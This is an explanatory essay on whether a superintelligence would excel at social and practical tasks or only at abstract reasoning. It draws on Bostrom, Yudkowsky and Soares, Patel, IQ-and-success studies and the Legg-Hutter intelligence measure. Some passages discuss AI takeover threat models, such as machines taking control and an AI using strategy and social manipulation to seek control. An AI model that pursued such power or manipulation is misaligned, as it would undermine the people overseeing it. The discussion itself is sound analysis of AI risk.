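# Could a superintelligence be better than humans at everything, or would it only calculate?

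## Two pictures of a superintelligence

A superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that is far more capable than humans at almost all the tasks people care about. The idea is almost as old as the electronic computer, and it is now central to the debate about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Part of that debate is about what such a system would be like. In the all-round picture, it would surpass people in practical, social and physical skill as well as in reasoning. In the calculator picture, it would be very good at abstract reasoning but would have little effect on the world by itself.

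The two pictures differ on how much of the work of building a new factory a superintelligence could do. Someone has to choose a site, persuade a landowner to sell, raise the money, design the plant, get a permit from a council whose voters may not want the traffic, order machinery, hire contractors, and deal with a supplier who sends the wrong pumps. On the all-round picture, a superintelligence could do nearly all of this itself, with robots or hired people doing the physical work. It would draw the plans, write to the landowner, work out what price she would accept, make the case to the bank, answer the council's objections, and direct the contractors by telephone. On the calculator picture, it would produce only an excellent floor plan, a load calculation for the roof, and a construction schedule. People would have to do the rest, at human speed.

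In both pictures, a superintelligence could produce the drawings. The pictures differ over whether it could also carry out the steps that involve other people, money and heavy objects. The calculator picture gives two separate reasons why a machine would fail at those steps. The system might be bad at bargaining, or it might be superb at bargaining but unable to reach anyone because it has no telephone.

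### What the word means

Most writers start from the definition in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defines a superintelligence as a mind whose cognitive performance is far above that of humans "in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*). Without the clause about domains, the definition would include pocket calculators. Wilks (2019), a critic of Bostrom, notes that computers have long outperformed people in narrow domains, from arithmetic to chess.

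The word "virtually" also matters, because some tasks leave no room for improvement. *Superintelligent* (Yudkowsky 2016), a short reference entry, requires a superintelligence to be, in every cognitive domain, either better than all humans by a significant margin or optimal, meaning that nobody could do better. A superintelligence could not beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, but it would still meet the requirement because its play would be optimal.

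Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote that entry, is one of the best-known advocates of the all-round picture. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states its thesis. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, the core of their definition is that a superintelligence is a mind much more capable than any human. By capable they mean good at prediction (anticipating what one will observe) and steering (selecting actions that lead to a chosen outcome). *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, on the book's website, gives a narrow example of each. The stock market predicts short-term share prices better than almost any individual investor, and the chess program Stockfish steers a chessboard towards checkmate better than any human player. A superintelligence, in their sense, would be good at both prediction and steering in every domain.

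*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, gives the most demanding of the recent definitions. It describes artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence, or ASI, has to exceed what large groups of human experts can do on virtually all tasks, across virtually all domains of human activity. The paper explicitly excludes AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because each is superhuman in only one domain. A system that only matched individual experts at everything would fall somewhere between AGI and ASI.

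Genewein and colleagues illustrate their high standard for an ASI by imagining tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years. That is about the size of a whole research field or a large corporation. An ASI would reliably outperform them, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The imaginary experts may use only the technology and learning of 2010, because people with better tools can do more, and people with unlimited tools could meet any challenge by first building a superintelligence and giving it the problem. For the factory, an ASI would therefore have to do the whole job better than an entire construction company with its lawyers and lenders.

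These definitions differ in whom a superintelligence must outperform, and nobody has the authority to choose among them. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that he knew of no single standard definition. He defines it as a system that is better than any human, and probably than all humans combined, at every cognitive task. He has in mind a gap more like the one between an average person and a mouse, and said that people tend to underestimate it by picturing an Einstein of every subject.

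Most of the definitions also depend on the word "cognitive". If bargaining with a landowner counts as a cognitive task, a superintelligence is good at it by definition. But a machine could meet Bostrom's definition and still botch the purchase if bargaining counts as something else, such as a gift of personality. Yudkowsky tries to close this gap by replying that charisma is itself a product of the brain. Genewein and colleagues give the broadest definition, which refers to all domains of human activity instead of cognitive ones. Their work doesn't cover forecasts about robotics or about the interfaces through which an AI would act on the world, so it doesn't explain how the machine would get a wall built.

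In *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Reason's reviewer accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of smuggling their conclusion into the definition of intelligence. The complaint has some force, because defining a superintelligence as a system that excels at persuasion doesn't show that engineers can ever build one, and a reader who accepts the word may not notice which abilities the definition includes. The complaint is weaker as an objection to discussing machines with these abilities. Yudkowsky and Soares want a name for such machines, and in *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, another page on the book's website, they say openly that they use "intelligence" to refer to capabilities and not to any particular inner process.

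### Where the two pictures come from

The picture of a superintelligence as better than humans at everything goes back at least to Alan Turing. In 1951, he thought that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes this passage in a timeline of early ideas.

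Irving John Good, a statistician and colleague of Turing's, gave the first famous definition. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) described a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and its successors could do better again. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough" to tell its makers how to control it. Later writers often leave out this condition, but *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, quotes it.

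Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine, so he was not simply a pessimist. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, which did not happen. But he knew how far the computers of his own day were from his definition. In another sentence, from the collection at organism.earth, he gives the machine the advantage "in speed and accuracy for routine calculation" and man the advantage in imagination. That is close to the calculator picture, and it was a fair account of the computers of 1965.

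For decades afterwards, the record of AI also fitted this picture, as programs became superhuman at one thing at a time. Bostrom himself listed pocket calculators, chess programs and bats, which interpret sonar better than people do, as examples of narrow superiority. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that the cleverest chess program could not find its way to city hall, and that a self-driving car with a chessboard in full view of its camera could not submit a legal move. Someone who extrapolates from this record would expect a machine that calculates inconceivably well and does nothing else.

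Fiction encouraged the same picture. In *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the "smart one" in Hollywood screenplays, a brilliant inventor or chess player whom the writers balance with a lack of common sense, street cunning, manual dexterity or charm. Villains are written this way too. In the film *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, a supposedly brilliant AI tries to wipe out life on Earth by lifting a city into the sky with rockets and dropping it, with robots standing guard for the heroes to fight. In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky and Soares report that they asked GPT-4o, a 2024 chatbot, whether Ultron had more effective methods available, and it produced a long list. They argue that an opponent who overlooks what half the audience can see is not clever. This is a sound criticism of the film, but real machines might still turn out strong in some abilities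 and weak in others, for reasons unrelated to screenwriting.

Yudkowsky had attacked the stereotype well before the book, in MIRI's *The Power of Intelligence*. He writes that many people associate intelligence with book learning, and picture someone such as the chess grandmaster who can't get a date, the professor who couldn't survive outside a university, or Dustin Hoffman's character in *Rain Man*. His counterexample is the human species. Five million years ago, other animals had claws, shells and venom, while our ancestors had soft fingers too weak to break a tree. Nobody looking at those fingers would have predicted steel, the editing of DNA or footprints on the Moon. He then asks why an AI with an internet connection would need a programmer to build it a robot body before it could do anything interesting. The essay is a good argument against the idea that intelligence is a minor talent,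 but it is weaker evidence about a single machine, because our ancestors had fingers, each other and a great deal of time.

Bostrom's book developed the all-round picture most fully, though it was more cautious in one respect. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to his chapter on cognitive "superpowers", lists strategy and social manipulation among the skills that would matter most to an AI that sought control. But in the same chapter Bostrom allows that AI systems might have very uneven skills, and that some narrow skills could produce others. A system that excelled at AI research might build itself the social skills it lacked. Similarly, Good's argument depends on only one of the intellectual activities in his definition, the design of machines. A machine could therefore start out as the calculator picture describes and later gain other skills.

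Published descriptions of the calculator picture often come from people who reject it and are unlikely to present it at its best. The philosopher Susan Schneider offers a related but more careful view. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel report, she distinguishes superintelligence from "savant" AI, which far exceeds humans in restricted applications but remains far below them in others. Schneider treats savants as a serious possibility and doubts that AI must progress from narrow skill through human-level ability to superintelligence. A savant is not a superintelligence on any of the definitions above. The disagreement between the two pictures is therefore partly about which kind of machine will be built, and only partly about what a superintelligence could do.

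### Capability, power and agents

Three ordinary words need fixed meanings before the quarrel can get anywhere.

Capability is what a system can do when it has the tools, data and access that a task needs. One could test whether an AI is capable of buying the factory site by giving it a telephone line, the land records and a budget, and seeing what it pays. Power is the ability to change one's surroundings, including what other people do. If an engineer then cuts the telephone line, the AI keeps its capability but loses nearly all its power. Conversely, an official with little capability can have the power to stop the factory for a year if it needs their approval.

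The *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction for general readers from 2016, takes up two common doubts that show why the distinction matters. One is that people imagine AIs as nerdy humans, "brilliant at technology but clueless about social skills". That is a doubt about capability, and a test of social skill could in principle answer it. The other is that even a machine far smarter than Einstein would be "just one program, sitting in a supercomputer somewhere". That is a doubt about power, and it would survive any test result, since a program might negotiate brilliantly and still have no one who does what it asks. (Whether "one program" is the right image is another matter. Genewein and colleagues point out that a single ASI might consist of millions of copies working in parallel.)

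An agent is a system that chooses actions over time in pursuit of an aim, as opposed to one that only answers questions. If asked for the best opening bid on a piece of land, a question-answering system would only name a figure. An agent with the aim of acquiring the land would make the bid and, if it was refused, try again or look at the plot next door. Stockfish is a very limited agent that acts only on a chessboard. The word "superintelligence" can refer to either kind of system. An archived Wikipedia article on superintelligence first defines it as a hypothetical agent, then also allows the term for problem-solving systems, such as superhuman translators or engineering assistants, whether or not they act in the world.

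These terms separate three questions that people in this debate tend to combine. The first is whether any machine could surpass people at bargaining, managing and handling tools as well as at mathematics. The second is whether thought alone gives power, so that a sufficiently capable system would find its own way to get money, helpers and machinery. The third is what danger follows. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* sets out Bostrom's case as a list of premises and similarly puts the arrival of a superintelligence in one premise and its gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else in another.

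Being superintelligent is different from being powerful. An all-round superintelligence on a computer with no connections might accomplish very little, at least until someone acted on its advice. A system that could only break into other computers would not meet any definition of superintelligence, but it might have a great deal of power. Even great power need not be unlimited. Genewein and colleagues take the prospect of ASI seriously, but they insist that it would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, and they do not assume that it could cure ageing or restore the climate.

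Danger also depends on what the power is used for. A capable and well-connected system with harmless aims might build the factory and stop. A system with no aims of its own could still do harm if people misused it. The *Superintelligence FAQ* mentions an enemy government that asks its machine to help invent superweapons, and even a pure calculator might be able to do that.

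## Is intelligence book learning or everything a brain does?

Whether a superintelligence could talk a landowner into selling depends partly on what "intelligence" means. If it means book learning, a machine with an enormous amount of it would look much like a calculator. Yudkowsky and Soares use the word much more broadly. Critics reply that a broad definition doesn't establish what a real machine will be able to do. Much of the dispute is over how to interpret the fact, which neither side denies, that the cleverest people are seldom in charge.

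### The charisma argument

Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes meet the objection that charismatic politicians, chief executives and pop stars get further in life than nerds do. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* they accept the observation and deny that it counts against them. Their argument has four steps:

1. Charisma, cunning, common sense and dexterity come from the brain, as skill at engineering does.
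2. In the debate about AI, "intelligence" means whatever separates human brains from mouse brains. It does not mean whatever separates scholars from politicians.
3. Humans far outdo mice at oratory and marksmanship as well as at engineering, so intelligence in this sense includes all of these skills.
4. A machine with at least as much intelligence as a human would therefore have social and practical skill too, and would be no mere scholar.

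The claim that charisma comes from the brain is the easiest to accept. As Yudkowsky and Soares put it, "charisma isn't a substance produced by your kidneys". Some of the processes behind it are unconscious, so a charming person may not know how she does it, but they still happen in the brain, and a stroke can take away someone's tact as well as their arithmetic. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks charm is a kind of magic, but to conclude that a machine could be charming, one must also assume that a computer can do whatever a brain does.

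The step about mice defines the word "intelligence" and, like the definition of superintelligence, doesn't settle what companies will build. Yudkowsky and Soares can say that a system superb at mathematics but hopeless with people lacks part of what they call intelligence, but their definition doesn't rule out that a company will build one. The argument doesn't show that all the abilities they count as intelligence will arrive together.

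Brains also do many things that people wouldn't call intelligence. They regulate breathing, make people hungry and wake them in the night, so a skill isn't a form of intelligence just because it comes from the brain. The comparison with mice rules out the clearest cases, because mice breathe and get hungry too, but it leaves some doubtful ones. A mouse is nimble, a soldier can aim a rifle partly because he has hands, and charm depends partly on a face and a voice.

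Psychologists usually define intelligence as more than scholarship but less than everything a brain does. Strenze (2015), in *Intelligence and socioeconomic success*, starts from the psychologist Linda Gottfredson's definition of intelligence as a very general capability to reason, plan, solve problems and learn from experience. She adds that it is "not merely book learning, a narrow academic skill, or test-taking smarts". Her definition would cover working out what the landowner wants, but it is less clear that it covers making the landowner like you.

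For machines, whether these skills occur together matters more than what we call them. In people, many of them do. Strenze cites John Carroll's review of 460 data sets, which found that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on the others. Many psychologists attribute this to a general ability that all the tests draw on, and others to a favourable upbringing that improves every score. A machine has neither a human brain nor a human childhood, so we can't assume its skills will cluster the same way.

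The clustering may also be weaker for social skill than for the reasoning that the tests measure. Strenze describes Satoshi Kanazawa's theory that general intelligence evolved to deal with problems that were new to our ancestors, while older tasks, such as finding food or cooperating with other people, are handled by specialised mechanisms in the brain. The theory has critics, and Strenze does not try to settle the matter. If the theory is right, charm and algebra depend on different mechanisms, and a machine could have one without the other.

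### Patel's dilemma

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, objects to the wide definition for a different reason. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), he recalls defining intelligence to someone as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel thinks this was a fair reply, and says that by his definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

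One could instead define intelligence as skill at handling abstract concepts and rotating shapes in the head, which is roughly what IQ tests measure. But the most powerful people do not have the most of that skill. "The physicists are not running the world", Patel writes, and he suspects that extreme power may correlate more closely with height than with this kind of intelligence. So when people warn that a superintelligence would be powerful, their claim seems either true by definition, if "intelligence" means power, or unsupported, if it means abstract reasoning.

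Stalin is a weaker example than he seems, because his achievements show what he could do with the power of the Soviet state. Comparing his capability with other people's would require giving them all the same staff, money and starting position. Nobody has done this, but the definition covers a wide range of domains, and it is hard to believe that Stalin would have done best at bridge design or medicine. So one can keep the wide definition and deny that Stalin comes top. But if a ruler achieves so much mainly because of his office, a machine with great capability and no office might achieve rather little. Patel does think that power comes mostly from authority and trust.

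Patel's point about training is harder to answer. He grants that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. But developers currently make AI systems smarter by training them on particular tasks worth money, such as coding, and he doubts that getting better at those tasks has much to do with gaining power. The charisma argument doesn't address the possibility that a machine could have all of those skills and drives while the machines companies actually train have only some of them.

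A reader of the essay replied that an AI "trained on the right data" could combine the understanding of a great physicist with the social intuition of a Trump, and that thousands of copies could then work together. Patel could agree, since he doubts whether anyone is using the right data. His own description may be too narrow, though. Selling, negotiating and managing also make money, so developers have a reason to train AI to do them. Large language models also learn from huge quantities of ordinary writing, including speeches, love letters and quarrels, before they get extra practice at code. It will take experiments to find out how much social skill they learn this way, and researchers have begun to measure how well AI systems persuade people.

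### Ability, income and leadership

Researchers have compared intelligence test scores with income, promotion to chief executive and election to office. These comparisons allow a partial check on Patel's claim that abstract reasoning predicts power poorly, though no one has given IQ tests to a large sample of dictators.

The usual measure is a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. At 1, two quantities rise together in a perfect straight line, and at 0 they show no such tendency. Strenze collects correlations between intelligence tests and many kinds of success, each from a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones.

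| Kind of success | Correlation with intelligence | Studies pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Level of education reached | .56 | 59 |
| Supervisor's rating of job performance | .53 | 425 |
| Level of occupation reached | .43 | 45 |
| Productivity of the group one leads | .33 | 14 |
| Becoming the leader of a group | .25 | 65 |
| Income | .20 | 31 |
| Popularity within a group | .10 | 38 |
| Success in negotiation | .07 | 5 |

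The numbers are lower where success depends more on other people's goodwill. This is roughly what Patel would expect, and it is a reason to doubt that a machine will bargain well just because it is good at mathematics. But the figure for negotiation comes from only 862 people, so it is not very reliable.

The figure for income is Strenze's own, from studies of 58,758 people. It is as high as the correlation between people's income and their parents' income, and twice as high as the correlation between income and extroversion. Another meta-analysis, which leaned towards workers within single firms or occupations, put the correlation between intelligence and income at .27. *Smart and rich?*, a Macmillan textbook figure based on Jay Zagorsky's work, gives a correlation of .30 from a survey that followed 7,403 Americans for 25 years. In *Do you have to be smart to be rich?*, Zagorsky (2007) estimated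 that each extra IQ point raised income by $234 to $616 a year, other things being equal, but he found no clear relationship between IQ and wealth. That helps Patel's case, because wealth is closer to power than income is.

These correlations don't prove that intelligence causes success. Clever people may do well because they solve everyday problems better. But a well-off family might also raise both a child's scores and her prospects, and some colleges and employers select people by their test results. Scores still predict success when researchers compare people with similar parents, and Strenze concludes that ability and background each have a separate effect.

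Military records give a better view of people at the top. Sweden used to test nearly all young men for military service, before they had careers. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer matched the records of 1.3 million men with company registers in *Are CEOs born leaders?* and found about 26,000 who had gone on to run a company. At 18 the men had taken cognitive tests of reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. Psychologists had also interviewed them and rated their "noncognitive ability", including emotional stability, persistence, initiative and willingness to take responsibility. The median chief executive of a large company had scored above 83 per cent of men in cognitive ability and 92 per cent in noncognitive ability, and was taller than 74 per cent.

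So in business, at least, intelligence in the narrow sense counts for more than height. Adams and colleagues estimated that noncognitive ability had a weight of 58 per cent in becoming a chief executive, cognitive ability 31 and height 12. This result fits Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of intelligence, which includes persistence and an outgoing manner because the brain produces them. But a machine that matched only the chief executives' cognitive ability would lack the noncognitive ability that counted for most.

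The median chief executive of a large company earned more than 99.9 per cent of the population, yet about 5 per cent of the men, over 60,000 of them, had a better combination of traits. All the traits together explained only about a tenth of the chief executives' extra pay. Adams and colleagues describe the traits as apparently necessary but not sufficient for reaching the top. "Necessary" seems too strong for cognitive ability alone, since 31 per cent of these chief executives had scored in the lowest six of the test's nine bands, as had three quarters of all men.

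Politicians show a similar pattern. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2016), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, studied every municipal politician in Sweden and found that they were, on average, significantly smarter and better leaders than the general population. The 2017 version reports that this holds even after accounting for family background. Local councillors are very different from Stalin, but voters and parties evidently select for ability to some extent.

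The evidence on the highest earners is less settled. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared the cognitive ability and pay of 59,000 Swedish conscripts. Average ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, which is equivalent to an IQ of 115 and higher than about 84 per cent of people. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than those just below them, but earned about twice as much according to Linköping University (2023), where Keuschnigg works.

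Luck could produce this pattern even if ability always helps. A blog post, *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*, explains a mathematical model by Denrell and Liu in which each success makes the next one more likely. Very able people do well in the model, but they are rare. Many more people are moderately able, and those who get lucky early go on to succeed so often that they reach the top, where they outnumber the very able.

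The levelling-off may be peculiar to Sweden, though. Terviö (2023) repeated the exercise with Finnish conscripts in a preliminary draft, *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, and found no plateau. Ability rose faster and faster towards the top of the pay scale, and 29 per cent of the men in the top 1 per cent of earners had scores in the highest of the nine bands. Terviö could not explain the difference from Sweden. A larger study he co-wrote, *Steeper at the Top* (Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö, 2024), covers more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway. In both countries the top 1 per cent of earners scored about one standard deviation above people with middling incomes. Cowen (2024) reproduces part of the study's abstract in *IQ matters more at the very top*.

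The studies differ more on how intelligence changes with pay among the highest earners than on how intelligent those earners are. In all three countries, the best-paid men were on average bright but well short of genius.

### A worked example

A short calculation shows why this is what we should expect if ability helps. The numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has a scale for measuring power. Suppose that ability and power both follow a bell curve and that the correlation between them is 0.3, as it was for ability and income in the American survey. To get a person's expected ability, we multiply their distance above the average in power by the correlation. Consider a ruler who is 5 standard deviations above average in power, a position that about one person in 3.5 million reaches:

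expected ability = 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 standard deviations above average

This is an IQ of about 122, which roughly one person in fifteen exceeds. Individual rulers would vary around that figure, with about 6 per cent above 145 and another 6 per cent below the population average.

The fact that most rulers are not geniuses is therefore no evidence that ability is useless. On the same assumptions, a person with an IQ of 145 is about a hundred times as likely as an average person to get that much power, but such people are so rare that most rulers still come from the far larger number who are moderately bright. Someone 5 standard deviations above average in ability has an expected power only 1.5 standard deviations above average, which is enough for a successful career but not a presidency. This explains why the physicists do not run the world, and it would hold even if physics were useful in politics.

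The figures for top earners fit this arithmetic fairly well. On a bell curve, the top 1 per cent average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, so with a correlation of 0.3 their ability should average about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. The Nordic researchers found about 1. The bell curve may not hold at the far extreme, particularly if success makes further success more likely, as in Denrell and Liu's model.

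### Humans and mice

Even if we knew the exact correlation among humans, it would be a poor guide to a mind far outside the human range, because a correlation depends on how much individuals differ in a trait as well as on how much the trait matters. In the example, each standard deviation of ability adds 0.3 standard deviations of power, and luck, family, looks and ambition account for the rest. If people differed ten times as much in ability, but each unit of ability still added the same amount of power and nothing else changed, the correlation would rise from 0.3 to about 0.95.

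Comparing people with mice makes it easier to see how intelligence affects success. Mice aren't intelligent enough to run a company, and luck or ambition couldn't make up for that. People differ much less from each other in ability, so the effects of those differences are easily lost among other advantages. People also compete with rivals who are nearly as clever as they are and can see through many of their schemes.

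Individual incomes also don't measure what clever people do for everyone else. Patel gives the example of Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, while Britain, which had many people like him, built a global empire. He adds that average IQ predicts the fortunes of nations much better than a person's own IQ predicts their income. Comparisons between nations are hard to interpret, since rich countries have better schools and health, which can raise test scores, but Trevithick's example doesn't depend on them.

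The comparison with mice is also limited, because hands and cooperation helped humans get ahead too. The calculation with the wider population assumes that extra ability helps as much beyond the human range as within it, which we can't check with data about humans. It also treats ability as a single quantity. A machine might be as far above people in mathematics as people are above mice and still be a poor salesman, in which case the landowner could turn it down as easily as anyone else who calls about her land.

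## What "better at everything" would have to mean

"Better than humans at everything" can mean better on average or better at each task taken separately. The comparison might be with an ordinary person, the best specialist in the world, a large organisation, or people with AI tools of their own. A machine that is excellent at mathematics and poor at selling meets some of these standards and fails others.

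### Better than whom?

Suppose the factory needs three skills, and we can score each from 0 to 1. A lawyer, an engineer and a negotiator are each excellent at their own job and poor at the other two. A machine is fairly good at all three.

| | Law | Engineering | Negotiation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Engineer | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Negotiator | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
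| Machine | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The machine has a higher average than any of the three people, but for every task, one of them does it better. A firm that employs all three scores 0.9 on every task, because it gives each task to the person who does it best. So a machine can be better on average than every individual and still do worse than a firm with three employees.

Most definitions of superintelligence require much more than a good average. To beat the best specialist in every subject, the machine would need more than 0.9 in each column, which no human has managed across the whole range of human work. To beat a large organisation, it would also have to match what specialists achieve together, such as checking one another's work and running hundreds of jobs at once. But in an organisation, the lawyer may misunderstand the engineer, and a simple question may go unanswered for a week.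 A machine that only equalled the best specialist in each column might therefore still beat the organisation, because it would have all three skills itself.

### A score for intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter made the best-known attempt to put every possible mind on one scale, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). (Both also contributed to the paper by Genewein and colleagues.) In words, they define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", as Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, quote it. In symbols, the score is:

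Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, or more exactly the rule by which it chooses each action, given everything it has observed so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, such as a game, a maze or a negotiation, which responds to the agent's actions with new observations and rewards.
- V(π, μ) is the value that the agent achieves in that environment, meaning the total reward it can expect to collect, on a scale from 0 to 1.
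- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest computer program that reproduces it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so simple environments count for most.
- Σ (sigma) is an instruction to add up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate.
- Υ (upsilon) is the total, the agent's intelligence.

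Suppose the sum covers only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits and therefore weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A machine scores 0.9 in the two simpler environments and 0.1 in the most complex one. A human scores 0.6 in each.

machine: (1/2 × 0.9) + (1/4 × 0.9) + (1/8 × 0.1) = 0.6875

human: (1/2 × 0.6) + (1/4 × 0.6) + (1/8 × 0.6) = 0.525

The machine is more intelligent by this measure, although the human does six times as well in the third environment. If that environment is the conversation with the landowner, the machine would have good drawings and a sound loan but no land to build on.

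The ranking also depends on the weights. If the first and third environments swapped weights, the machine would score 0.3875 and the human would still score 0.525, though neither had changed. In Legg and Hutter's formula, the weights depend on the programming language used to measure the programs. Another language may need a few more bits for one environment and a few fewer for another. Each added bit halves an environment's weight, and each bit removed doubles it.

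The weights also don't reflect what people care about. An environment with a complexity of 100 bits has a weight of less than one in 10³⁰. A landowner with a lifetime of memories and firm views on traffic would take far more than 100 bits to describe, so her refusal would hardly affect the machine's score.

Nobody can use the formula as a practical test, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program, and Legg and Hutter acknowledged that turning it into a test would take further work. Goldfeder and colleagues call the definition infeasible for a different reason: no system with finite resources could do well in every environment that a computer can simulate. That is a good reason not to make a perfect score the goal of research, but a scale can still rank two systems when neither can reach the top.

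### The case against one scale

Other critics doubt that such a scale would measure anything. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made this case for a general audience in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), arguing that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which most people could not do. In Kelly's view, each kind of mind has its own mix of strengths, and machines will add new mixes without ranking above us on a single scale.

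According to Chilson and Schwitzgebel, giving intelligence a single number would require someone to divide all thinking into types of task, weight each type, measure performance on each, and combine the results. One model might give an intelligence of 3.56, but there would always be another, about equally plausible, that gave a very different answer. The swapped weights in the worked case are a small example. They add that people favour the tasks and surroundings that suit them. We would do badly in the deep sea, and we can't work out a hundred digits of pi in our heads, yet we seldom count either against our general intelligence.

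They expect AI to have "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman insight with mistakes that few people would make, sometimes within a single subject. On this view, we can't dismiss a system because it botched an easy question, or infer from its high score on an IQ test that it would run a company well.

*Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, a December 2026 essay from Notes from the Circus, separately objects that nobody has justified treating intelligence as something that comes in equal steps. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, treated it this way when he wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, did the same when he compared successive models to a preschooler, an elementary school pupil and a clever high school student, and extrapolated from there. The traditional scale of mineral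 hardness has a similar limitation. Diamond scratches corundum and corundum scratches topaz, so the order is clear, but their ratings of 10, 9 and 8 don't stand for equal amounts of hardness. The objection is serious for anyone who extrapolates a curve of "intelligence". It is weaker against the idea of superintelligence, which requires machines to be better than people but not by any particular number of units.

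Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argue that human intelligence is specialised, and that people think of it as general because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Evolution shaped us to survive in the physical world, so we find walking easy and chess hard, while the reverse is true for computers. The paper's example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many people regard as the greatest chess player in history. He is good at chess only by human standards, because it is no longer difficult to write a program that plays far better.

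Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a brain could in principle learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that no brain has enough, and that people, whose memory and attention are limited, can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

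Both sides could be right about this without affecting the choice between the all-round picture and the calculator picture. Even if people are specialists, a machine could still beat them at their own specialities, as machines have at chess. The "no free lunch" theorem, which Goldfeder and colleagues cite, doesn't affect the choice either. It shows that, averaged over every conceivable problem, no learning method does better than any other. But most conceivable problems have no pattern to learn, and people are no good at those either, so a machine could fail at all of them and still surpass humans at everything humans do.

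Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to aim for something close to this. Their "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" could learn to exceed humans at anything important that people do, and also do useful things that people can't. They expect specialised systems to reach that level sooner, because these can use all their computing power on a narrow task. A superintelligence might then resemble a firm more than a person, with one program for the permits, another for the steelwork, and a third to divide up the work.

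### Pinker and Alexander

In the autumn of 2026, the dispute about a single scale became a public quarrel between Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger. They had already disagreed about GPT-3, an early language model, in 2022 emails with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and others, which Aaronson describes in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*. Pinker and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus were on the whole more impressed by the model's blunders, and Aaronson and Alexander by its abilities. Pinker and Aaronson then argued about whether it makes sense to treat intelligence as an amount that a machine could keep gaining.

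In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) argues that any intelligent system is "a mechanism which is good at solving some problems but ...", and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Pinker says people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a quantity and extrapolate from animals to dull humans, clever humans and finally machines that know everything.

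The charge about machines that know everything doesn't apply to most of its targets, because none of the usual definitions of superintelligence requires omniscience. The rest of the criticism deserves an answer, and Alexander gave one in an open letter of his own. He says his case doesn't depend on a theory of intelligence. He argues that, in the ordinary sense of the word, GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point a model in this series will be more intelligent than people. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no reason for that to happen just below human level.

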